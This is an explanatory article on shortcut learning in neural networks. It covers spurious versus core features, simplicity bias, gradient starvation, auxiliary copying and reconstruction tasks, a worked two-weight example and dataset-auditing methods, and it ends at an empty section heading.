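# Shortcut learning in neural networks and the use of copying tasks to redirect attention

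## What shortcuts and copying tasks are

Shortcut learning is the tendency of neural networks to solve a training task using a pattern that merely accompanies the right answer, instead of the property that makes the answer right. A network that does this scores well on new data that resemble the old, but fails when the pattern no longer accompanies the right answer. One remedy is to keep the original task and add a very simple copying task, in which the network must copy or reconstruct part of its input. The network then has to represent that part whether or not the original task requires it.

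Psychologists found the same problem in animals long before neural networks existed. In the early 1900s, a German horse known as Clever Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. In 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to the questioner's posture, which relaxed involuntarily at the correct tap. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not.

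### Shortcuts, core features and spurious features

Machine learning researchers had several names for this sort of failure, including "dataset bias" and "the Clever Hans effect", before *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped the cases together as shortcuts. The paper defines a shortcut as a decision rule that passes an "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed) test but fails an "out-of-distribution" test. For an i.i.d. test, researchers usually split their data at random into training and test sets, so that both come from the same distribution. An out-of-distribution test uses data that differ from the training data in some systematic way. Shortcut learning differs from overfitting, in which a network learns accidental features of its particular training examples and does badly even on the i.i.d. test.

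Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the definition with a toy problem. They trained a small network with three fully connected layers to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance once the researchers broke the link between shape and position. At least three rules fit the training pictures: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. More pictures of the same kind would not have revealed which rule the network had learned. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the image, could not have used position in this way, so the available shortcuts depend on the network's design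 as well as on the data.

A *core feature* is a property of the input that determines the correct answer, like the outline of the star. A *spurious feature* is correlated with the answer in the training data but doesn't determine it, like the corner in which the star appears. Geirhos and colleagues call roughly the same pair "intended" and "shortcut" features. A spurious feature in the data leads to a shortcut only when a network relies on it. In one of their examples, a classifier relies on the grass that cows usually stand on and fails to recognise a cow on a beach. In a more troubling example from the same paper, a classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly poorly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital system nearly perfectly, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and its predictions relied heavily on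 each hospital's pneumonia rate.

Which feature counts as core depends on what people want the network to do. In the star-and-moon pictures, position could be the intended criterion, but people expect the network to classify by shape. For most problems worth giving to a neural network, nobody can write that expectation as a formula. Collecting more data does not specify it either. Geirhos and colleagues point out that very large datasets still contain many spurious features, such as the grass that cows stand on in photographs.

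### Two cases from autumn 2026

The problem has persisted through several generations of networks. In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a comparison of human observers with more than 200 vision networks of varied design and training in *iScience*. Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) reports that the team altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories so that only some of the usual cues remained. Some pictures became solid black silhouettes. Others showed a surface pattern such as fur with no recognisable outline, or filled the frame with many small objects, which kept the inner detail but destroyed the overall contour. No network reproduced the human pattern across all the conditions, and the networks did worse than people when recognition depended on the silhouette alone.

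Earlier measurements also show that image classifiers often fail to identify an object's shape when its texture conflicts with it. In 2018, *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* tested VGG-19, a standard image classifier of the time, on 40 silhouettes, each overlaid with the surface texture of a different object. The network's first choice matched the silhouette for only 5 of the 40, and the correct shape ranked 209th on average among its possible labels. More recently, *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* tested five strong networks on a similar conflict between outline and texture. The networks classified correctly by shape in 35% of trials and by texture in 27%, while people scored 87% and 56%. The comparison is not quite fair, because the experimenters told people which cue to use and gave the networks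 no such instruction. But the networks' two figures add up to only 62%, still well below the 87% that people scored for shape alone.

Reliance on texture is less clearly a shortcut than the stars and moons example, since fur does belong to a cat. Geirhos and colleagues count it as one because the network treats one real attribute of an object as its whole definition, and so labels a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant.

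Researchers also disagree about the cause. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that purely feed-forward convolutional networks rely on texture because of their architecture, and that neither more data nor altered data will change this. If that were true of networks in general, an auxiliary training task would be unlikely to help. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) gives some reason to doubt it. More than 1,000 networks failed to match human performance on fragmented images, which fits Kayyam's view. But training on such images raised the networks' preference for shape above that of a model whose training images had been redesigned to teach shape. Training can evidently change which features a network uses, even where it does not close the gap with people.

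The second study of that autumn is a purer example. When X-rays pass through a metal, its crystal structure scatters them into a pattern of bright spots or rings called Bragg reflections. A specialist can use these to work out how much of each crystalline form, or phase, the metal contains. Redad Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University trained two networks to estimate the proportions of the two phases, alpha and beta, in the titanium alloy Ti–6Al–4V, and published the comparison in *Communications Materials* on 19 October 2026. Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* summarizes the study. Both networks trained first on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs. One then trained on simulated diffraction patterns, and both finished on the same small set of 250 real patterns.

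The two networks were similarly accurate on conventional tests. Robustness tests and maps of the image regions behind each prediction showed that the network without the simulated stage relied on background texture and pixel noise, while the other relied on the Bragg reflections. Pixel noise is not even a partial definition of an alloy's composition. In the reported design, the networks differed in the simulated stage, so that stage is the likely reason the second network relied on the reflections. *Exploring 2D X-Ray Diffraction Phase Fraction Analysis with Convolutional Neural Networks*, an earlier paper from the same group (Yue, Mehdi and colleagues), describes how to produce such simulated patterns. The simulated stage came before the final training instead of alongside it and involved no copying, but it is an example of extra training moving a network from a spurious feature to a core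 one without changing the final training data.

### Training and attention

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, its parameters. To train it, an engineer defines a *loss*, a single number L that is large when the network's outputs are far from the correct ones and small when they are close. The training program computes the gradient of the loss, which gives for every parameter the direction and rate at which L would rise if that parameter grew a little. It then moves all the parameters a small step the opposite way:

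θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ is the parameters, ∇L is the gradient and η is the step size. The program repeats this step many thousands of times on successive batches of examples, a procedure called *gradient descent*. The loss only compares the network's outputs with the correct outputs, and doesn't measure why the network produced them. If grass and cow predict the label equally well, a rule based on either one lowers the loss, and gradient descent tends to first learn the rule based on whichever is easier to extract.

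Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, have an explicit mechanism for selecting what to read. Take an input of several elements, such as the words of a sentence or the patches of an image. Each element i supplies a vector of numbers vᵢ, its *value*, and receives a score sᵢ for its relevance to the position that is doing the reading. (The score comes from comparing a vector computed at the reading position, the query, with one computed at element i, the key.) A function named softmax converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output o is the weighted average of the values:

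aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

o = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

If three elements have scores of 2, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If the first score rises to 5, the other two elements together have just over 1% of the weight. A transformer contains many components called *attention heads*, each of which does this calculation for every position.

An element with a weight near zero therefore adds almost nothing to the head's output, even when the correct answer depends on it. The small weight also shrinks the gradient that reaches the element through this head, so the weight tends to stay small. In this strict sense, redirecting attention means changing the scores. Researchers also use "attention" loosely for whatever features a network relies on, so even a network with no attention heads can "attend" to noise.

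### Adding a second task

The *main task* is the one people want the network to perform. An *auxiliary task* is a second task that engineers train alongside it for the sake of its effect on what the network learns; they may have no use for its answers. The two enter training through a joint loss:

L = L_main + λ L_aux

The number λ (lambda) sets the weight of the auxiliary task. At zero the task has no effect, and at a very high value the network becomes good at the auxiliary task at the expense of the main one. The gradient of the combined loss is ∇L_main + λ∇L_aux, so both tasks influence the parameters they share. If the network can already solve the main task on the training data using a spurious feature, L_main is close to its minimum and its gradient provides little pressure to represent the core feature, but the auxiliary term can still provide that pressure.

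Engineers add an auxiliary task in one of two ways. The first is to give the network an additional output with its own loss. *An Overview of Multi-Task Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Ruder, 2017) describes the most common layout, *hard parameter sharing*, in which all tasks use the same hidden layers and each has its own output layer on top. Every input can then serve both tasks, so the internal representation that yields "cow" must also yield the correct auxiliary output.

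Alternatively, they leave the network unchanged and mix extra examples into the training data. A language model that is learning letter-string analogies (abc is to abd as ijk is to what?) might also be trained on some plain copying problems. The model has one output and one loss, but training on the mixture is still equivalent to using a joint loss. If a fraction p of the examples are copying problems and every example counts equally, the average loss is (1 − p) L_main + p L_aux. Dividing by 1 − p gives the formula above with λ = p / (1 − p), so one copying problem in every five examples corresponds to λ = 0.25.

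Mixing in copying examples and adding an extra output are equivalent only in how they weight the tasks. With mixed examples, each input poses one task, so a network could in principle learn to copy on copying inputs and keep using its shortcut on puzzles. Mixing works only if the copying skill carries over to the puzzles. An extra output on the same input prevents this separation because the information has to be present in the representation that produces the main answer, though the main output may still not use it.

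### Copying and reconstruction

In a *copying task*, the correct output is already present in the input, and the network only has to locate and reproduce it. For example, a transformer receives the letters k r m t followed by a separator, and must output k r m t again. To produce the third letter, it has to find the m in the input and copy it. Typically, an attention head does this by giving the m a weight close to one and the other letters almost none. If the letters are random, the network can't use patterns in language to guess the next one, so it can keep the loss low only by reading the right position.

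In a *reconstruction task* the network recovers its input, or a hidden or corrupted part of it, from its internal representation. Return to the stars and moons, and let the network compress each picture of 784 pixels into 32 numbers. From those 32 numbers the main output must say "star" or "moon", and a second output must redraw the picture. The auxiliary loss is the average squared difference between the n original pixels xⱼ and the redrawn ones x̂ⱼ:

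L_aux = (1/n) Σⱼ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²

For the main task in its training form, the 32 numbers could record only position. But if the stars differ from one another in size and tilt, and the moons do too, position is not enough for the second output, because two different stars in the same place would produce the same drawing and the loss would stay high. The 32 numbers then have to include details of the figure itself. If all the stars were identical to one another, and so were all the moons, position alone would determine what the second output should draw, since stars and moons never share a corner in training, and reconstruction would add no pressure to represent shape. Even when the figures vary, the numbers still record position, because the drawing needs it, so the main output can still use it.

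Copying tasks keep the original input available, so they train a network to find the right element and move it to the output. In reconstruction tasks, the network must produce the output from its representation alone, so it learns to retain enough information there. A network that copies well may therefore keep no summary of the whole input, and one that reconstructs well may have no attention head that matches one element with another.

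The reasoning behind both goes back to early work on training a network for several tasks at once. Ruder, who credits most of it to the computer scientist Rich Caruana, lists ways a second task can help the first. When data are noisy or scarce, the second task provides more evidence about which features matter. Ruder calls this attention focusing (attention in the loose sense). If a feature is hard to learn through one task but easy through another, the network can "eavesdrop" by learning it through the easier task. The simplest way to arrange this is with a *hint*, a method Yaser Abu-Mostafa proposed in 1990, in which the network is trained to predict the important features directly. Ruder also warns of *negative transfer*, in which an unrelated second task worsens performance on the first.

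Caruana's example from the 1990s was a network that learned to steer a vehicle from images of the road. A network trained only to steer tends to ignore lane markings, which take up a small part of the image and are missing from some roads. Caruana added outputs for the position of the markings and other properties of the road, and trained them together with steering. The shared hidden layer then had to represent the markings, and the steering output could use that representation. The extra outputs were not needed after training. However, training them required a person or simulator to supply the true position of the markings for every image, whereas in copying and reconstruction tasks the input itself provides the correct output.

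## Why training settles on a shortcut

The lane markings in Caruana's example were useful for steering, yet a network trained only to steer tended to ignore them. Two tendencies of gradient descent help explain why. The first, *simplicity bias*, is that networks learn features that are easy to extract before those that are hard to extract. The second, *gradient starvation*, is that once an easy feature fits most of the training examples, little error remains for the network to learn anything else from.

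### Easy features first

Simplicity bias began as an explanation of why neural networks usually do well on new data of the same kind as their training data, even though they often have enough parameters to memorise the whole training set. Devansh Arpit and colleagues in 2017, and Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues in 2018, attributed this to a preference for simple functions.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made the idea precise and showed the harm it can do. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. If all positive values belong to one class and all negative values to the other, the boundary needs only one piece. If the classes alternate in five bands along the number line, it needs four.

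The researchers then built datasets in which one simple feature and many complex ones each fully determined the label. The networks relied only on the simple feature. Scrambling all the complex features didn't change their answers, even in a dataset with 249 of them. The networks could learn the complex features, and reached 100% accuracy with them once the researchers removed the simple one. The same thing happened with images that stacked a handwritten 0 or 1 (from MNIST) on top of a photograph of a car or a truck (from CIFAR-10). Four standard image networks classified these images by the digit and ignored the photograph, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

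In a further experiment, the simple feature gave the right answer only 95% of the time, while each complex feature always did. Networks of six sizes scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data, although relying on any complex feature would have given a perfect score. They scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on the training data, which is higher than the simple feature alone allows, so they had presumably memorised many of the examples where that feature gave the wrong answer.

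The result for the stacked images may be less extreme than it looked. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) examines the most important components of networks trained on the same kind of data and finds that these components generally do pick up the photograph. Both findings can be true if the networks represent the photograph but their output doesn't depend on it.

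The strength of simplicity bias also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares plain stochastic gradient descent with the newer Muon optimiser on handwritten digits with an added pixel that predicts the label only in training. Plain gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, because its bias favoured the more prominent digit. With a bright pixel, Muon did better because it learned both features at the same time. Simplicity bias is therefore harmful only when the spurious feature is easier to learn than the real one.

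### A worked example

The effect is easiest to see in a model with two weights. Let the label y be +1 or −1. The core feature equals y. The spurious feature equals 3y in 95% of cases (the majority) and −3y in the other 5% (the exceptions). The model multiplies the core feature by a weight w_c and the spurious feature by a weight w_s, and adds the results. Its *margin* m is this sum times y, so m is positive when the answer is right and grows as the model becomes more confident:

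majority: m = w_c + 3w_s

exceptions: m = w_c − 3w_s

Logistic regression uses the loss log(1 + exp(−m)). Each example then contributes to the gradient in proportion to its remaining error, e(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(m)). This is 0.5 when the margin is zero and almost nothing when the model is confidently right. With the sign reversed, so that a positive number raises the weight, the average gradients are:

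core: 0.95 e(w_c + 3w_s) + 0.05 e(w_c − 3w_s)

spurious: 3 × [0.95 e(w_c + 3w_s) − 0.05 e(w_c − 3w_s)]

Both weights start at zero, so every example has an error of 0.5. The gradient is 0.475 + 0.025 = 0.5 for the core weight and 3 × (0.475 − 0.025) = 1.35 for the spurious weight. The core feature always predicts the label correctly, but its weight gets the smaller gradient because the spurious feature's values are three times as large.

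With a step size of 1, the weights become 0.5 and 1.35. The majority now has a margin of 4.55 and an error of about 0.0105, so its contribution to the core gradient falls from 0.475 to about 0.010. The total core gradient is now 0.059, mostly from the exceptions, compared with 0.378 after the same first step without the spurious feature.

| Steps taken | w_c | w_s | Margin, majority | Margin, exceptions | Core gradient from majority | Core gradient from exceptions |
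|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.475 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.35 | 4.55 | −3.55 | 0.010 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.23 | 4.26 | −3.14 | 0.013 | 0.048 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 0.76 | 3.38 | −1.17 | 0.031 | 0.038 |
| 23 | 1.87 | 0.61 | 3.71 | 0.03 | 0.023 | 0.025 |

After the first step, this model is confidently wrong about the exceptions, so their errors are close to 1 and outweigh the much smaller errors of the 95%. The exceptions therefore push the core weight up and the spurious weight down. The model classifies the majority correctly after one step but needs 23 to classify the exceptions correctly too. From then on, the core weight keeps growing, more and more slowly, while the spurious weight levels off near 0.49. It stops moving when the two groups push it equally hard in opposite directions, which for small errors happens at w_s = ln(19)/6. The spurious feature's share of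 the decision therefore shrinks towards zero, but if training stops early, the model still relies on it.

According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), a simplified network learns the spurious feature faster than the core feature at first if βₛ(2α − 1) > β_c, where βₛ and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features and α is how often the spurious feature agrees with the label. In the example, the left side is 3 × 0.9 = 2.7, which is also the ratio of the first two gradients, and the core feature's strength is 1. With a strength of 3, the spurious feature would be learned faster at first whenever it agreed with the label in more than two-thirds of cases.

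### Gradient starvation

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, gave gradient starvation its name. They considered a class in which every example has one feature and only a fraction r of the examples also has a second. Neither feature ever occurs in the other class, so either one alone is conclusive. Suppose that training stops once the network classifies every example of the class with confidence c. They proved, under some simplifying assumptions, that its confidence on an example with only the second feature is then at most

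1 / (1 + ((1 − c)/c)^r)

If a tenth of the examples have the second feature and the network is 99.99% confident on its training examples, this limit is 72%. The second feature is just as informative as the common one, but every training example that has it also has the common one, so the network soon gets those examples right without using the rarer feature.

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) defined the idea formally in *Gradient Starvation*. One feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens in a simplified model of wide networks when two features of unequal strength occur together in the data. In a two-dimensional toy problem, they shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes, and a network with 500 hidden units then ignored one of the dimensions. Longer training,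 a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation did not change this.

They also describe a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can fit the book perfectly by following the arrows. In their view, the harm is that nothing in training then pushes it to learn chess, not that it learns about arrows. Models that match images to captions can suppress features in a similar way.

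This suggests preventing the error from vanishing instead of hiding the arrows. *Spectral decoupling* does this by adding a penalty on the square of the network's output, so that extreme confidence brings little benefit. The researchers tested it by training networks to tell coloured digits 0–4 from 5–9. Colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training scored 23.7% on the test, and the penalty raised this to 68.4%, close to the 75% maximum set by label noise. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the colour, both networks scored 9.4%, so both had learned to use colour. The penalised network was less confident in its colour-based predictions, so the digit's shape could determine the answer when the two disagreed.

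On celebrity photographs, where hair colour was the label and gender was the spurious feature, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the subgroup where a model does worst, here blond men, who made up 0.85% of the training images. Average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. The digit results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the test conditions to tune both the penalty and the methods they compared it with.

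### Exceptions that a network memorises

The two-weight model can handle its exceptions only by using the core feature. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analyse the same problem with general numbers. They point out that the widest-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature, and that gradient descent on this loss approaches that classifier if it runs long enough. But when they replaced the single core number with a rich description of handwritten digits, even the widest-margin classifier relied on the spurious feature. Its accuracy on test data with the correlation reversed fell as the training correlation got stronger.

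They give two reasons. First, the imbalance in the table above makes the correction slow. The second reason is geometric. Separating many varied digits takes larger weights, so the smallest weights that fit the data classify most examples by the spurious feature and use the digits mainly for the few exceptions.

A model can also fit the exceptions without learning anything general. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, gave a linear model 300 inputs. One was a core feature equal to the label, one was a spurious feature ten times as large that agreed with the label in 90% of training examples, and the other 298 were random noise. The model classified all 1,000 training examples correctly. But even after 50,000 training passes, it scored below 40% on test data in which the spurious feature agreed with the label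 only 10% of the time. It classified about 90% of the test examples correctly when the two agreed and about 30% when they did not.

The noise makes this possible because each exception has its own random pattern of 298 numbers. If training adds a small multiple of that pattern, multiplied by the sign of its label, to the noise weights, the exception's margin rises in proportion to the number of noise inputs, d. The effect on any other example is a sum of random positive and negative terms, which grows only as √d. With enough noise inputs, the model can therefore correct each exception separately with little effect on the other examples. Puli and colleagues proved that if the exceptions are few enough and the spurious feature is large enough, this combination of shortcut and noise needs smaller weights than any solution that relies more on the core feature.

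The model in this experiment had fewer parameters than training examples. A large network can usually memorise far more. Once it has memorised the exceptions, its error on them disappears too, so training no longer pushes it towards the core feature.

### When there are no exceptions

If the spurious feature in the worked example always equals 3y, its gradient is always three times the core gradient, so its weight stays three times the core weight however long training continues. The core feature supplies only a tenth of the model's output. On a test example where the spurious feature has the opposite sign, the margin is w_c − 9w_c = −8w_c, so the model gets every such example wrong.

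Tachet des Combes and colleagues brightened every photograph of a dog, darkened every photograph of a cat, and trained a standard network to tell dogs from cats. It scored 100% on new photographs altered in the same way and 43.2% on unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing. The training photographs still showed whiskers and ears, but the network could fit all of them using brightness alone.

More data of the same kind would not have helped. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain why by treating learning as data compression. The cost of a rule p on N training examples is

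cost(p) = L(p) + N × D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and D(p) is the average number of extra bits needed to correct its predictions. Suppose a rule based on shape takes 1,000 bits more to describe than one based on colour, but saves 0.2 bits per example. Colour is then cheaper below 5,000 examples and shape is cheaper above. If colour is never wrong in training, shape saves nothing, and colour remains cheaper at any N.

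The researchers tested this on coloured digits, estimating the length of each rule from how quickly a network learned it. The theory predicted how much data it would take for a network to switch from one feature to another, and these predictions had a correlation of 0.976 with the amounts at which real networks switched. However, real networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden change. More data could also lead networks to rely on a shortcut. When the images carried watermarks that were complicated to learn but predicted the label better than the digits did, networks used the digits at moderate amounts of data and the watermarks when they had more.

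The variety of the data matters as well as the amount. For instance, variety can determine whether a transformer learns a rule about position or an induction head, which is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Marty and colleagues also suggest that pretraining makes a complex rule easier to learn afterwards. That would fit the titanium study, in which the model trained on simulated diffraction patterns before the 250 real ones.

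The missing error can also arrive indirectly. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, trained small transformers on a cellular automaton, a row of 0s and 1s in which each cell updates at every step according to its neighbours. The loss left out every position where any of 8 of the 32 possible neighbour patterns occurred. Networks that predicted a single step got 63.1% of the excluded cases right, about as many as a constant answer would. Other networks predicted four steps in a row, feeding each prediction into the next, so a wrong guess about an excluded pattern caused errors later at positions that the loss did cover. These networks got 96.7% of the excluded cases right. An auxiliary task supplies the missing error more directly.

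### Learning all examples at an equal rate

Slowing a network down on the easy examples might help if the trouble begins when it fits them too quickly. Puli and colleagues suggest aiming for the same margin on every example. In the worked example, the two margins are w_c + 3w_s and w_c − 3w_s, which are equal only if w_s is zero. Ordinary training doesn't push margins to be equal, because the loss keeps falling as one margin grows, whatever the others are.

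Yang, Puli and Ranganath (2025), in *Learning Is Not A Race*, applied this idea to transformers, using a copying task that contained a shortcut. In the simplest version, the network sees one letter, then 50 letters of padding and a separator, and must output the first letter. In 80% of the strings, the easy ones, the padding repeats the next letter of the alphabet, so a g is followed by 50 h's. In the other 20%, the hard ones, the padding is random. The core rule is to copy the first letter, while the shortcut is to read any padding letter and go back one place in the alphabet.

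A network that starts with its attention spread over the whole string is far more likely to find the shortcut than the core rule, because the shortcut can use any of 50 positions and the core rule can use only one. The shortcut seems more complicated, since it requires knowing the alphabet, but a feature can be easy to learn simply because it appears in many positions.

The researchers trained four-layer transformers on 400 such strings, with ten random starts for each setting. The loss on the easy strings fell to zero within the first 50 updates. After that, only the hard strings produced error, and the network could either memorise them or find the core rule. All the networks fitted the training data perfectly and got all the easy test strings right. On hard test strings, accuracy fell as the researchers packed more strings into each input, even though the number of strings per update stayed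 the same. With the longest inputs and the widest networks, the worst runs did no better than picking one of the 26 letters at random. Longer inputs contain more unrelated letters to use as fingerprints, and wider networks can store more of them.

They tried two remedies together. One is a penalty on large margins:

L = L_ce + λ log(1 + average of (f_k − f_c)²)

L_ce is the ordinary loss, f_k is the network's score for the correct letter, and the average is over the wrong letters c. As the margins grow, the ordinary loss falls but the penalty rises, so the network settles on a moderate margin instead of quickly developing large margins on the easy strings. A variant penalises how much the margin varies between the wrong letters. The other remedy is learning-rate warm-up, which starts training with very small steps and gradually increases them.

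The decisive test used five-letter sequences and 2,000 letters of padding. With ordinary training, the network again fitted the training strings perfectly but got only about 30% of the letters right on easy test strings, so it had not even learned the shortcut properly. With the variant penalty and 1,000 warm-up steps, the networks copied every easy and hard test string perfectly.

The penalty accounts for most of the improvement. At λ = 4, networks trained with the first version of the penalty got 78.0% of the letters right with warm-up and 59.3% without it. Warm-up alone gave 24.6%, no better than ordinary training. Without warm-up, halving the penalty's strength, λ, to 2 lowered the score from 59.3% to 8%. These comparisons cover only the easy test strings, on which the shortcut also gives the right answer. They show how far a network learned something that carries over to new strings,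 but not which rule it learned.

The gains were smaller outside this task. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an older language model, to repeat a word hidden in the middle of a sentence. In the easy sentences, the word also appeared at the start. Accuracy rose from 86.3% to 98.1% on sentences from the King James Bible and from 70.3% to 76.6% on Shakespeare. In a puzzle about finding the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to the end of one of its arms, accuracy rose from 28.9% to 65.5% with two arms, where picking an arm at random would be right half the time. With five arms, it rose only from 0.1% to 11.7%.

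Equal learning also depends on hard examples. If every string were easy, a network using the shortcut could give them all the same moderate margin, and the penalty would have nothing to correct.

### Shortcuts that become available late

The number of exceptions can also depend on how soon a shortcut starts to work, as Chen, Liu and colleagues show in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence* (2026). They trained transformers to continue sequences in which each number follows from the previous three by a fixed rule. All the arithmetic is modulo 127, so the numbers start again from 0 after 126. In one example each number is the sum of the last three:

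qₜ = qₜ₋₁ + qₜ₋₂ + qₜ₋₃

Subtracting the same equation for the previous number gives a second formula that is true of the same sequences:

qₜ = 2qₜ₋₁ − qₜ₋₄

The sequence 1, 2, 3, 6, 11, 20 satisfies both formulas. The second, for instance, gives 11 = 2 × 6 − 1. It needs only two earlier numbers instead of three, but one of them is four places back, so it cannot predict the fourth number, which is the first the network has to produce. Chen and colleagues call this formula a shortcut with a delay of 1. Other rules have shortcuts that reach further back, so their delays are longer.

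This shortcut is milder than using brightness to tell pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, because it is never wrong on a valid sequence once it applies. The exceptions are the first few predictions, where it fails. A delay of 1 gives one exception per sequence, and a delay of 13 gives thirteen.

The networks had two layers and trained on 300,000 sequences, out of about two million possible starting triples. To find out whether a network used the original rule or the shortcut, the researchers gave it random numbers that followed no rule, so the two formulas predicted different answers. With delays of 1 and 3, the networks learned the shortcut readily but had trouble learning the original rule. With delays of 5 and 7, they learned the shortcut first and the original rule later. With delays of 9 and 13, they tended to learn the original rule directly. The boundary isn't sharp, though. In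 another run with a delay of 9, the network used the original rule for the early predictions and the shortcut for the later ones.

They also changed the outcome without changing the data. The training loss adds up the errors at all positions, so with a delay of 1 the failure at the first prediction is a small part of the total. When they gave that prediction 40 times its normal weight, a network whose rule had a delay of 1 followed the original rule at every position they tested. This is like counting each exception in the worked example 40 times. The extra weight also slowed learning at the later positions, where the shortcut would have been an easier solution.

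In harder versions of the task, the networks sometimes learned only the shortcut. When each number depended on the previous four, they succeeded only with rules that had a two-term shortcut. When sequences followed either of two three-term rules and the network had to work out which, it reached about 95% accuracy if at least one rule had a shortcut with a delay of 1, though it still failed at the first prediction. If both rules had longer delays, none of the networks Chen and colleagues tried learned to predict new sequences, so removing a shortcut leads to the core rule only if the network can learn that rule.

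## Testing which part of the input a network uses

Chen and colleagues could design a decisive test because they knew both formulas that a network might use. With photographs or medical records, practitioners don't know the competing rules, so they have to gather evidence in stages. They can start with the dataset, which takes the least work to check and can be checked before training anything. Then they can test the network's answers, and finally its internal components.

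### Auditing the dataset

A spurious feature can become a shortcut only if it predicts the label and the network can extract it from the input. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) measures these two conditions separately with G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. The journal *npj Digital Medicine* has published the work, according to ICT&Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (July 2026).

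G-AUDIT examines the attributes recorded for each example, such as a patient's age or the year of a photograph. An attribute's *utility* is its mutual information with the label:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label Y, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty left after learning the attribute A. If two labels are equally common, H(Y) is 1 bit. An attribute that agrees with the label 95% of the time, like the spurious feature in the two-weight model, leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty, so its utility is 0.71. An attribute that agrees half the time has a utility of zero.

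*Detectability* is how well a separate network can predict the attribute from the input alone. When the label affects the input, as a disease affects an X-ray, G-AUDIT trains one such network for each label, because a single network might guess the attribute by recognising the disease.

The researchers audited 25,331 photographs of skin lesions that a classifier would sort into malignant and benign. The riskiest attributes were the year of collection and the height and width of the image, with utilities of about 0.05 and detectabilities above 0.86. Age had a utility of 0.035 but was hard to detect (0.11). Skin colour was easier to detect (0.42) but had no utility. Image size has no bearing on whether a mole is cancerous, but it can reveal which camera or clinic an image came from. The networks could predict the original size even though the researchers had resized all the images to the same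 dimensions. According to ICT&Health, one of the clinics behind a skin cancer dataset mainly treated high-risk patients, while the other was a general practice that used a different camera.

A yes-or-no attribute with a utility of 0.05 would agree with an evenly split label roughly 63% of the time. To estimate the possible harm, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the images that was always visible and agreed with the label to a chosen degree. They then tested the trained classifiers on images where the mark always pointed to the wrong label. When the mark's utility matched that of the real attributes, the classifiers' AUC fell by about 0.2. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one, so guessing gives 0.5.) This drop is a worst case, since real attributes are harder to detect than the mark.

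An audit can only cover attributes that somebody recorded. One clinic often put rulers in its photographs to track lesion growth, but the audited records had no entry for rulers, so G-AUDIT could detect them only through a related attribute. A core feature would also score high on both measures, so someone who knows the field has to decide which attributes are legitimate. Removing the illegitimate ones may not be enough, because networks can switch to other hidden patterns, as Dartmouth Health reports from research on X-rays.

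An audit also can't show whether a particular network uses the attribute. A common check is to freeze a trained network and train a new final layer to predict the attribute from its internal representation. If the new layer succeeds, the network represents the attribute, but its answers may not depend on it. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* describes a way to vary the correlation. In a set of chest X-rays, patients with fluid around the lungs were about three years older on average than the others. The researchers left out selected patients until the gap was 11.2 years, and networks trained on the remaining X-rays represented age more strongly.

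Checks on representations can also raise false alarms. *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for auditing medical images, combines many such checks. In a test of 12 of them on synthetic data with no shortcut, three still reported one. Requiring at least seven to agree removed the false alarms. But only five of the 12 found a weak shortcut that had been planted, so this rule would have missed it.

### Test sets where the features conflict

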